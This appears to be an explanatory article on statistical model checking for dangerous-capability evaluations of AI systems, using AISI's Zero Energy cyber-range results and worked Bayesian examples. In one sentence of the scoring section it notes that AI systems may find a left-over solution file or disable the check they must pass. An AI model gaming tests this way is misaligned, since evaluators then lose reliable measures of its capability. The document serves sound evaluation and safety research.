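# Statistical model checking in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI systems

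## How evaluation runs become an estimate of danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system (a language model, or an agent built on one) can carry out tasks that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or planning work with a dangerous pathogen. Developers run these evaluations before they release a system, and government bodies and independent laboratories run their own. Each evaluation produces a record of successes and failures on a limited number of tasks, but developers and governments need to judge what the system would do elsewhere, for example whether it is likely to complete a certain kind of attack. To infer this from the record, evaluators rely on a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions and fitted numbers that gives a probability for every result the evaluation could have produced. Statistical model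 checking tests whether those assumptions describe the results well enough to support that judgement.

A test from late 2026 serves as an example throughout. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network named Zero Energy to measure AI systems' skill at cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI systems broke into the network in every completed run and that an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. Concluding from these counts that the newer systems can break into well-defended networks, or that the older one is unlikely to, requires a chain of seven links, each with its own assumption: the choice of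 tasks, the elicitation procedure, the runs, the scoring, the statistical model, the capability estimate and the risk estimate.

### From tasks to scores

The choice of tasks should follow from a risk model, an account of how an AI system could contribute to a particular harm. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how evaluators should map the pathways to harm, derive capability thresholds from them (abilities that indicate severe risk and should trigger a response), and then write tests for each threshold. This assumes that the tasks fairly represent the pathway, but that assumption can fail quite easily. AISI found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area does not establish that a system offers little help in another. Zero Energy tests a fairly narrow set of conditions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models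 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. It also lacked the cloud identity services that most organisations now depend on.

The next step is elicitation, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as unlocking or enhancing a system's abilities after training, in order to measure them at a level relevant to the evaluation's purpose. The elicitation procedure is everything evaluators do to achieve this. They may reword the prompt, supply tools such as a command line, let the system make several attempts and keep the best, wrap it in software that guides its steps, or train it further on similar tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which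 such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. A success rate therefore depends on the procedure as well as the system, and a better procedure might produce a higher rate.

The assumption at this link is that the evaluators tried about as hard as the person they are worried about would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets the standard at the effort of "a motivated bad actor", but concedes that further improvement is always possible and that there is no clear stopping point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that ties the effort to the resources of the actors in each threat scenario, but gives it only partial credit because it does not specify those resources. Evaluators can also overestimate capability if they refine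 a prompt on the same tasks that they later report, because the result then partly measures their refinement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends separate sets of tasks: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remainder for the final result alone.

A run is one attempt by the system at one task. Evaluators repeat runs because the same system under the same procedure can succeed once and fail the next time, even with its randomness setting at zero. They usually assume that the runs of a task are independent and share one unchanging probability of success. This assumption fails if a provider changes how it serves the system without notice, and missing runs may weaken it too. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy ended early because of an infrastructure fault. Leaving it out does no harm if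 the fault was unrelated to how the run was going, and Mathur describes it as unrelated. But the median run of that system lasted 42.6 hours, and slower runs, which may be the ones going badly, have more time to encounter a fault. This matters little with one lost run in twelve, but it would matter more if many runs were lost.

Evaluators score each run as a success or a failure, assuming that the score reflects the ability they want to measure. The objective in AISI's Zero Energy evaluation was unambiguous: to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. But a configuration error let the systems reach internal services without first compromising the external machines, so a success there does not include the initial break-in that AISI had meant to test. In other evaluations, a system may find a solution file left in the test environment or disable the check it is supposed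 to pass. When the answers are written, another language model often grades them. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that if the grader is also random, the estimated probability describes the system and grader together rather than the system alone.

### From scores to a probability

The statistical model is meant to estimate the success probability, usually written θ (theta), which is the share of runs that would succeed if evaluators could repeat the task indefinitely under the same conditions. In practice, they must estimate θ from only a few runs. The table gives invented results for five tasks with ten runs each.

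| Task | Successes | Mean estimate of θ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 92% | 72% to 99.8% |
| B | 9 of 10 | 83% | 59% to 98% |
| C | 1 of 10 | 17% | 2% to 41% |
| D | 0 of 10 | 8% | 0.2% to 28% |
| E | 0 of 10 | 8% | 0.2% to 28% |
| All runs pooled | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |

If θ were 5% for task D, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. If θ were 30%, it would be 0.70^10, or about 3%. The likelihood is this probability of the actual results, considered as a function of θ. For s successes in n independent runs, it is θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n − s). Values of θ with a higher likelihood account for the data better, but the likelihood does not give the probability of any value. Calculating that also requires a prior, a distribution that expresses what was plausible before the runs. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that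 the total is one gives the posterior distribution, which describes the probabilities of the different values of θ given the data.

The table uses a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand. The posterior is then a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and its mean is (1 + s)/(2 + n). For task D this gives 1/12, or 8%, although the system never succeeded. The choice of prior has a large effect when runs are few. A common alternative, the Beta distribution with both parameters at one half, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and lowers the mean for task D to 4.5%. The 95% interval in the table leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. For task D it still includes success rates above one in four, so ten failures in ten runs only weakly support the claim that the system is unlikely to complete this attack.

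Such an interval is called a credible interval, and it contains θ with 95% posterior probability. Many evaluation reports instead give a confidence interval, which comes from a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. The usual formula is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known θ. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained θ only 92.5% of the time, and smaller evaluations did worse. The formula fails when every run succeeds or every run fails, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, that point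 would be 100%, whereas the 95% credible interval from a uniform prior runs from 75% to 99.8%.

A capability estimate generalises from particular tasks to a kind of task, so evaluators have to decide which tasks it covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of work at NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, the success rate across the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because a different choice of questions would have given a different score. They also assume that the chosen questions resemble a sample from that population.

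The last step, from a capability estimate to a risk estimate, assumes that the measured probabilities also hold in real use, or are at least an upper bound. Risk also depends on the number of attempts. A system that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 65% probability of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, which matters if an attacker can keep trying after nine failures. However, an attack may also require things that no AI system supplies. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, illustrates this with two results from biology. In one study, non-experts with an AI system had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 participants did the laboratory work itself, AI systems from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed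 it.

### Precision, fit and validity

The pooled row of the table gives a success rate of 40%, with an interval from 28% to 54%. If the evaluators ran each task 100 times and success rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to roughly 36% to 44%. The width of the interval reflects the precision of the estimate, meaning how closely the data determine θ if the statistical model is right.

But the statistical model behind that row is plainly wrong, because it assumes that all fifty runs share one success probability. If that probability were 40%, a given task would succeed in all ten runs in about 1 in 10,000 evaluations and fail in all ten in about 6 in 1,000. The table has one task that succeeded every time and two that failed every time. Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning more variation between groups of runs than independent runs with a common probability would produce.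 Evaluators can check a model's fit, meaning whether it can account for such patterns, by simulating results from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. This is called a posterior predictive check. Running the same five tasks more times does not fix a bad fit, because it only narrows the interval around a number that describes none of the tasks.

The misfit affects what can be predicted about the next task. If one treats the five observed rates as draws from a wider population, the standard small-sample interval for the population average runs from −23% to 103%. This range is impossible for probabilities, and its width shows that five such uneven tasks leave the average nearly unknown. In a milder case from NIST's data, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. Results on the table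 questions were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions than results on the logic questions. The average conceals this difference. A hierarchical model can represent it by giving each question its own difficulty, drawn from a shared distribution. NIST notes that hierarchical models also offer some ways to check their assumptions.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. It defines content validity, one part of construct validity, as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of that phenomenon. The success rates in the table could be precise, and a hierarchical model could fit them well, even if the tasks had little to do with a real attack. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list construct validity, generalisation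 to other settings and uncertainty as separate open problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that users want a reliable estimate of capability, and that even a reliable benchmark is only a means to it.

For Zero Energy, these questions have very different answers. Precision is decent for so few runs. Fit is hardly testable, because there is only one network and every completed run of the two newer systems ended the same way. Any success probability near 1 is consistent with that data. A hundred more successes for GPT-6.2 Astra would raise the lower end of the interval from 75% to about 97%, but would not address the missing defenders or the mistaken starting position. In remarks published in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre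 (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, similarly warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

### What depends on the answer

The real danger may still be as large as the score suggests, or larger. AISI tested the systems with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary users cannot do, but better agent software, a larger budget or a human guide could each have improved the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's view that the tests establish minimum capabilities, not upper limits. AISI had itself underestimated the systems, expecting that none released in 2026 would solve the network.

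An estimate that is too low can lead a developer to release a system widely without sufficient safeguards, and someone may then find a technique that elicits dangerous capabilities the evaluators missed. A deliberately pessimistic estimate is not automatically safe, because overestimating the danger can keep a useful system from the people who would use it to defend networks. CSIS argues for getting capable systems to defenders before attackers have them.

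Developers' safety frameworks commonly require extra safeguards when a system reaches a capability threshold, so an estimate near a threshold can determine how the developer releases it. Regulators have also begun to ask about the quality of these estimates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged British organisations to reassess their resilience and to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

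Independent testing can also change a system before release, as a biology evaluation from the same autumn shows. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several versions with different safeguards. Its knowledge scores exclude refused questions, so they measure what the system can answer rather than how much help a member of the public would get. An early version, with its external filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of one set of hazardous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its preliminary findings four days later, and the public release followed on 17 November.

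## How simulated data test a fitted model

A posterior predictive check uses the fitted statistical model to simulate many evaluations (the replicated data), each the same size as the real one. If the real evaluation stands out among them, the model fits poorly.

*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) traces the method to a 1967 paper by Guttman. In 1980 Box described a related check that simulates from the prior alone. Rubin applied the posterior version in 1981 and formally defined it in 1984. Gelman and colleagues then extended it to comparisons that involve the statistical model's unknown parameters as well as the data.

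### The procedure

In the check described below, y stands for the real results and θ for the parameters of the statistical model, such as a success probability.

1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior distribution, p(θ | y).
2. Simulate a complete set of replicated data, y_rep, using that value of θ.
3. Compute a test quantity T, a number that summarises some feature of the results, for both the real and the replicated data.
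4. Repeat this several thousand times and compare the real values of T with the replicated ones.

The first two steps produce draws from the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

The integral averages the predictions for every possible θ and gives more weight to values that the data support. The replicated data therefore vary both because runs are random and because θ is uncertain.

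Analysts often summarise the comparison as a tail probability, also called a posterior predictive p-value:

P(T(y_rep, θ) ≥ T(y, θ) | y)

The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations in which the replicated value of the test quantity T is at least as large as the real one. A share near 0 or 1 means that the statistical model rarely produces values like the real one. The real value of T is the same in every simulation if T depends only on the data, but if T also depends on the model's parameters θ, the analyst recomputes the real value for each draw of θ.

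Gelman and colleagues advise plotting the values as well, because a tail probability doesn't show how large a discrepancy is or where it lies. In one example, they fitted a model to death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the rate climbs ever more steeply with age. The tail probability for an overall measure of misfit was 6.3%, which is hard to interpret alone. A plot comparing the real death rates with nine replicated sets showed that the misfit was mostly at the oldest ages.

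### Ten tasks with ten runs each

Suppose an AI system attempts ten tasks, ten times each. It fails every run on five tasks and succeeds in every run on three. It succeeds six times on one of the remaining tasks and four times on the other. In total, it succeeds in 40 of 100 runs.

The simplest statistical model gives all 100 runs the same success rate. With a uniform prior, the posterior for that rate is a Beta distribution with parameters 41 and 61, centred on about 0.4. Replicated data from this fit contain about 40 successes on average, which matches the real total. A better test quantity is the number of unanimous tasks, those where all ten runs agree. At a rate of 0.4, a task is unanimous with probability 0.6^10 + 0.4^10, or about 0.006, so the expected number among ten tasks is about 0.06. Averaging over the uncertainty in the rate raises this to 0.08, but the real data have eight.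 More than nine in ten replicated evaluations contain no unanimous tasks, and the probability that one contains eight or more is below one in a billion.

A test quantity that depends on θ leads to the same conclusion. For each task, the squared difference between the observed and expected numbers of successes is divided by the variance that independent runs would produce, and the results are added up. This sum averages 10 for replicated data, or 1 for each of the 10 tasks. For the real data, it is 80 at a success rate θ of 0.4.

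The misfit matters because it distorts the probabilities that a risk assessment would use. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. Under the single-rate fit, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.6^10, or 0.994, but the system succeeded at least once on only five of the ten tasks. An attacker who cannot risk a failure needs a reliable system. Under the same fit, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.0001, but the system succeeded in all ten runs on three of the ten tasks. The fit therefore overstates how many tasks the system can do and greatly understates how reliably it does them.

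A beta-binomial model removes the assumption of a common rate. It gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability of s successes in n runs of a task is then

C(n, s) × B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to arrange s successes among n runs, and B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The values that make the data most probable are about 0.075 for α and 0.114 for β. A Beta distribution with such small parameters has most of its probability near 0 and 1, so most tasks are nearly impossible or nearly certain for the system. The table compares the two fits at their best-fitting values.

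| Test quantity | Real data | Single rate | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 runs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Unanimous tasks | 8 | 0.06 | 7.9 |
| Tasks with at least one success | 5 | 9.9 | 5 |
| Tasks with ten successes | 3 | 0.001 | 2.9 |

About 64% of evaluations simulated from the beta-binomial fit have eight or more unanimous tasks, so the real data no longer look unusual. A full Bayesian check would draw α and β from their posterior instead of fixing them. The simulated data would then vary more, because ten tasks leave both parameters quite uncertain.

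Passing this check is limited evidence for the beta-binomial. It has one more parameter than the single-rate model, which controls how much tasks differ. The number of unanimous tasks largely determined that parameter's fitted value, so the model should match that number closely. The model could also be wrong in ways that the table cannot reveal. If the three solved tasks all involved web servers and the five failures all involved industrial equipment, the beta-binomial would treat a systematic difference between two task families as random variation. Evaluators could look for this by using the gap between the families' success rates as another test quantity. If every run had failed, a single rate near zero would reproduce the data, and the check could not detect differences between tasks.

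### New runs, new tasks and new families

Anyone simulating replicated data must decide what to keep fixed and what to draw again. Gelman and colleagues distinguish replications that keep the same parameters, replications that draw new ones from the prior, and mixed versions that keep only some. The user guide for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, treats prior and posterior predictive checks as two cases of one idea, with intermediate versions for hierarchical models. The choice should match the prediction that evaluators want to make.

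| Question | Kept from the fit | Drawn afresh |
|---|---|---|
| What would more runs on these tasks show? | Each task's success rate | Runs |
| What would other tasks of this kind show? | The distribution of rates across tasks | Task rates and runs |
| What would other families of tasks show? | The distribution of families | Family parameters, task rates and runs |

The same fitted model can give a much wider range of predictions for new tasks than for repeated ones. Suppose evaluators want to predict how many of ten tasks will have at least one success in ten runs. If they repeat the original tasks, the beta-binomial fit predicts five or six in about 95% of simulations, because each task's earlier results strongly constrain its success rate. If they write ten new tasks of the same kind, it predicts two to eight in about 98% of simulations. A model can therefore pass a check that simulates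 only new runs on the original tasks without having its predictions for new tasks tested.

Predicting results for new task families requires data from several families. Ten tasks from one family don't show how much families differ, so any such prediction comes from the prior. AISI's Zero Energy results come from a single network, so they can be used to check a model's predictions for further runs against that network, but not its predictions of how success varies between networks.

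### Choosing a test quantity

In the worked example, the total number of successes is uninformative about the model's fit because the single rate could be adjusted to match it. The tail probability for the total is slightly above 0.5, and it would be about the same for almost any distribution of the 40 successes across tasks.

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, give an extreme example in which the model assumes that data follow a bell curve with unknown mean and known variance, and the test quantity is the sample mean. The posterior for the unknown mean concentrates around the sample mean, so the means of replicated datasets fall above and below the sample mean about equally often. As the sample grows, the tail probability approaches 0.5, even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that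 it has no mean. The check confirms only that the posterior is centred around the sample mean, which is true whether or not the bell curve describes the data well.

A useful test quantity is one that the risk estimate depends on and that the model was not fitted to match. If an attacker can retry, evaluators can check the share of tasks with at least one success. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the share of tasks on which every run succeeds is more relevant. If an attack combines several skills, evaluators should check how often the same system succeeds at all the component tasks. If a safety threshold concerns the hardest tasks, they should compare real and replicated success rates on those tasks, since a good fit on the easy ones may hide a poor fit there.

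Evaluators should also choose these test quantities before they examine the results. There are infinitely many, so someone who searches long enough will find one that gives the desired answer.

### The objection that the data count twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same results to fit the statistical model and to judge the fit. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, argue that this can make the check far too lenient. They simulated data in five groups, four with averages between 0.01 and 1.98 and one with an average of 6.96. They then fitted a hierarchical model that assumes the groups' true means follow a bell curve, and used the largest group average as the test quantity. The tail probability was 0.41, so the check did not detect a problem. The outlying group's data had pulled the estimate of its mean towards 6.96,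 so the replicated data for that group were also high.

Bayarri and Castellanos found the same leniency in larger simulations. Statisticians usually want a p-value to be calibrated, meaning that if the statistical model is correct, the p-value falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, below 0.10 in 10%, and so on. The posterior predictive p-values instead clustered around 0.5, even with 200 groups. The check also had low power, so it seldom detected a wrong statistical model. When they drew the means of ten groups from a strongly skewed distribution, almost none of 1,000 simulated data sets gave a p-value of 0.05 or less.

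Their proposed remedy removes the information in the test quantity from the data before fitting. It replaces the usual posterior with a partial posterior proportional to p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(t | θ), where t is the test quantity's value in the real data. The resulting tail probability was 0.01 for the five groups, and it was 0.05 or less in 42% of the data sets with skewed means.

One of their examples applies the same kind of beta-binomial model as the ten-task example to deaths after heart surgery on infants at twelve English hospitals. Bristol had the highest death rate. With the highest rate among the hospitals as the test quantity, the ordinary check gave 0.23 and the partial posterior version gave 0.00 to two decimal places. An ordinary check could miss a task family that is unusually easy for an AI system in the same way, because the evaluation has the same structure.

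Gelman (2007) replies in *Comment* that the objection mistakes the purpose of the check. All statistical models are wrong, so he sees little value in a procedure designed to reject a true one exactly 5% of the time. The check is meant to show where replicated data differ from real data and whether the difference matters. In his election example, 12.6% of the real elections switched parties, while the share was between 13.0% and 14.3% in 95% of the replicated data sets. The misfit was clear but too small to matter in practice. A statistical model that reproduces the features an analyst cares about may be adequate even if other features show it to be false.

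He also rejects the demand for calibration. A tail probability of 0.2 means that, under the fitted statistical model, 20% of future data sets would be at least as extreme as the real one, and this interpretation needs no correction. Gelman (2014) gives the same defence in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* and adds that he prefers to do these checks graphically.

Gelman's most practical suggestion is to keep only the fitted distribution of group means and simulate new groups from it. Bayarri and Castellanos had kept each group's fitted mean, although they wanted to test the distribution from which the means came. Their results already include a close approximation to Gelman's method, which gave a p-value of 0.03 for the hospitals instead of 0.23. Simulating new groups therefore removes only part of the problem, because the same approximation gave 0.13 for the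 five groups and 0.05 or less in only 6% of the data sets with ten groups and skewed means.

Bayarri and Castellanos agree with Gelman that a very small tail probability is a safe sign of misfit, so the single-rate model above still fails. A moderate value is much less informative, particularly with only ten tasks. This limits evaluators even if, like Gelman, they aim to explore misfit, because a check that rarely detects an unusual group will miss much of it.

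### Checks on held-out results

A more direct remedy is to test the fitted model on data that were not used to fit it. In *Comment*, Larsen and Lu (2007) leave out one group at a time. They fit the hierarchical model to the other groups, draw a plausible mean for the missing group from that fit, simulate the group's data, and compare the simulated data with the real data. Their example has five groups, with averages of 1.36, 1.67, 1.57, 1.34 and 4.44. On an overall measure of misfit, the fifth group's tail probability was 0.287 in the ordinary check but 0.007 when the group was left out. It rose to 0.074 after they replaced the normal distributions with ones that allow more extreme values, although a measure of misfit in the group means alone still gave 0.022.

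This method requires a new fit for each group and produces many p-values, some of which will be small by chance. A simpler alternative is to split the data once. Moran and colleagues fit the statistical model to one part, y_obs, and compare its predictions with the other part, y_new:

P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new)

Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same basic method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*. Moran and colleagues prove that the method's p-values are calibrated for large samples and a broad class of test quantities. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 predictors, the held-out check detected when the model had fitted noise, but the ordinary check did not. Calibrating the ordinary p-values did not help, because they contained no information about misfit and rescaling could not add any.

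Splitting the data has drawbacks too. The model is fitted to fewer data, the result depends on how the data are split, and some test quantities make sense only for the complete data set. These drawbacks are serious for an evaluation with ten tasks. Even so, Gelman, who defends the ordinary check, finds "something particularly compelling about external validation and cross-validation".

The choice of what to hold out, like the choice of replication, determines which predictions evaluators test. If they hold out two runs from every task, they test predictions about more runs on those tasks, and a statistical model that only memorised each task's success rate could do well. They must hold out whole tasks to test predictions about new tasks, and whole families to test predictions about new families.

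Evaluators can also use held-out results to score and compare statistical models. A scoring rule assigns a score to a predicted probability based on what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, so both overconfidence and excessive caution worsen the score on average. A common choice is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, where scores closer to zero are better.

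In the ten-task example, one can leave out each task in turn, refit both statistical models to the other nine, and compute the probability each model assigns to the actual result on the missing task. For a task with no successes, this probability is 0.004 under the single-rate model and 0.44 under the beta-binomial. For a task with ten successes, the probabilities are about 0.00004 and 0.2. The single-rate model does better on the two mixed tasks, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.24 against about 0.01 each for the beta-binomial. The natural logs of the probabilities for all ten tasks sum to −62 for the single-rate model and −18 for the beta-binomial. The beta-binomial therefore predicts these tasks much better than the single-rate model, but this does not show that it is adequate.

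### Calibration plots for successes and failures

Most evaluation runs end in either success or failure, and standard plots work badly for such data. A common choice is a bar graph that compares the observed numbers of successes and failures with the simulated ones. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) calls this graph "almost always useless", because even a statistical model with one parameter can match the overall proportion of successes exactly.

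Säilynoja and colleagues recommend calibration plots, which show whether events with a predicted probability of, say, 70% happen about 70% of the time. The usual method sorts predictions into bins and compares each bin's average prediction with its observed rate, but different bins can produce very different plots. They therefore favour an algorithm called pool adjacent violators, which sets the groups automatically. It orders the runs by predicted probability and merges neighbouring runs wherever the observed success rate would otherwise fall as the prediction rises, so the resulting curve never decreases. A band computed from replicated data shows how far the curve would stray from the diagonal by chance if the predictions were perfectly calibrated.

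They demonstrate this with predictions of whether traps in city apartments would catch cockroaches. A model with one overall probability was calibrated but could not distinguish likely apartments from unlikely ones. A more detailed model could distinguish them, but its predictions for apartments without cockroaches were not confident enough. A third, which modeled the chance of catching none separately, stayed within the band and made a wider range of predictions. Bar graphs had shown no meaningful difference between the first two models.

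A calibration plot ignores which runs belong to the same task, so it can miss a model's failure to account for differences between tasks. In the ten-task example, the single-rate model predicts 0.4 for every run, and 40% of runs succeed, so the plot shows one point in exactly the right place. Evaluators therefore also need to check how results vary between tasks.

When one outcome is much more common than the other, most predictions crowd towards one end of the scale, as *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence* (2026) notes when applying these plots to medical data. If an AI system fails most dangerous tasks, the part of the curve for high success probabilities will be based on very few runs, although it may matter most for the risk estimate.

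### Testing every part of the statistical model

Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, present a method that reduces the need to invent a test quantity for each possible fault. They rewrite every random element of the statistical model, including the data, in terms of independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. If the parameters come from the prior and the data come from the statistical model, a single draw from the resulting posterior follows the prior distribution, averaged over all the data sets that could have occurred. So if the statistical model is correct, one posterior draw of the uniform numbers should also be uniform and independent. Standard tests can then check for extreme values, uneven distributions, or unexpected relationships.

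The single-rate model shows how this could work in an evaluation. In this model, each run can be given a hidden number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the run succeeds if its number is below the success rate. Once the results are known, evaluators draw a number for each run, uniformly between 0 and the rate if the run succeeded and between the rate and 1 if it failed. At a rate of 0.4, the 100 numbers look uniform overall, because 40 of them are below 0.4. But the numbers are all below 0.4 for the three tasks where every run succeeded, and all above it for the five where every run failed. A test for dependence between the numbers and the task labels would detect this misfit, even if evaluators had not thought to count unanimous tasks.

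Posterior draws from the same data are not independent, so Covington and Miller test each draw separately and combine the p-values with a method designed for dependent tests. In their experiments, false alarms stayed close to the intended rate at the usual thresholds. Unlike splitting, this approach uses all the data and needs only one fit. However, the same statistical model can be written in several ways, and a fault in one part can show up in another, so evaluators would still have to work out which assumption had failed. In one of Covington and Miller's examples, unexpectedly extreme data also make the estimate of the overall spread far too high.

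### What a check proves

Statisticians disagree about how a failed check fits into Bayesian reasoning. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking and revising a statistical model fall outside Bayesian confirmation theory, which describes how evidence changes the probabilities of hypotheses already under consideration. They compare good statistical practice to hypothetico-deductive science, in which researchers try to refute a hypothesis by testing its predictions. On this view, a check can count against a statistical model even when nobody has proposed a better one.

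Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checks are important, because a posterior only identifies the least bad parameter values among those allowed. But he thinks tail probabilities are too ambiguous to settle whether a model is adequate. In one example, he fitted a straight line to data with a visible curve. His measure of curvature gave a tail probability of 0.116, which most analysts would not regard as grounds for rejection. When he added a curvature term to the model, the term's estimated value was clearly above zero. He then searched for a pattern that would count against the expanded model, even though it had the same form as the process that generated the data. A measure built around that pattern gave a tail probability of 0.032. He concludes that analysts should use a check to notice a possible problem, then add the missing structure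 to the model and estimate it.

In the ten-task example, this means estimating how strongly runs of the same task resemble each other. Under the beta-binomial, the correlation between two runs of a task is 1 / (α + β + 1). It would be zero if all tasks shared one rate, but the best-fitting value is 0.84. This is more informative than knowing only that the single-rate model failed, and the fitted beta-binomial can replace that model. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten runs of a new task then falls from 0.994 to about 0.5.

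Both approaches are useful, at different points in a risk assessment. The failed check is reason enough to withdraw the figure of 0.994 before anyone has a better one. Kruschke's approach supplies a better figure, but that figure depends on which expanded model the analyst chooses. If some tasks are impossible for the system, it may never succeed at a task it has failed ten times. The beta-binomial gives such a task about a 5% chance of at least one success in its next ten runs. The ten-task data fit both accounts, and only more runs on the failed tasks could begin to show which is right.

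## Simulation tests of hierarchical models for evaluation data

Nobody knows the true success rates in a real evaluation, so a check can show that a statistical model conflicts with the results but not how far its estimates are from the truth. A simulation study can measure this error because the analyst chooses the true rates. The analyst generates artificial runs from those rates, applies an estimation method as if the rates were unknown, and repeats this many times. This measures the method's bias, the average difference between estimate and truth, and its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth. Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual confidence interval this way.

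One can calculate the bias exactly in a small case. The system discussed earlier succeeds in 10% of runs, so it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An evaluator with only five runs might put the observed success rate into the same formula. All five runs fail in 59% of such evaluations, which gives an estimate of zero. Exactly one run succeeds in another 33%, which gives an estimate of 89%. Averaged over every possible result, the estimate is 37%, or 28 points too low. The average estimate is too high when an attacker needs ten successes in a row. For a system that succeeds in 90% of runs, it is 63%, while the true chance is 35%.

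### How partial pooling moves an estimate

Hierarchical models reduce such errors by using the results of other tasks. For runs within tasks within domains, such as network intrusion or malware analysis, a common version is

y_dt ~ Binomial(n_dt, p_dt)

logit(p_dt) = μ + a_d + b_dt

a_d ~ Normal(0, σ_domain), b_dt ~ Normal(0, σ_task)

Here y_dt is the number of successes in n_dt runs of task t in domain d, and p_dt is the task's success rate. The logit, or log-odds, is ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability into a number that can take any value. The overall average is μ, a_d is the domain's departure from it, and b_dt is the task's departure from its domain. The two σ parameters are standard deviations that measure how much domains and tasks vary.

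The estimate for a task is a compromise between its own runs and the rest of its domain. If m is the domain's average log-odds, the most probable log-odds x for a task with s successes in n runs satisfies

s − n × p = (x − m) / σ_task²

where p is the success rate that corresponds to x. The left side is the gap between the actual and expected successes, which grows with the number of runs. The right side is the penalty for departing from the domain average, which is smaller if tasks vary a lot. The table applies this to a task that failed every run, in a domain where the typical task has a 60% success rate.

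| Runs, all failures | Task's own rate | Estimate if σ_task = 1 | Estimate if σ_task = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 21% |
| 10 | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 0% | 12% | 4% |

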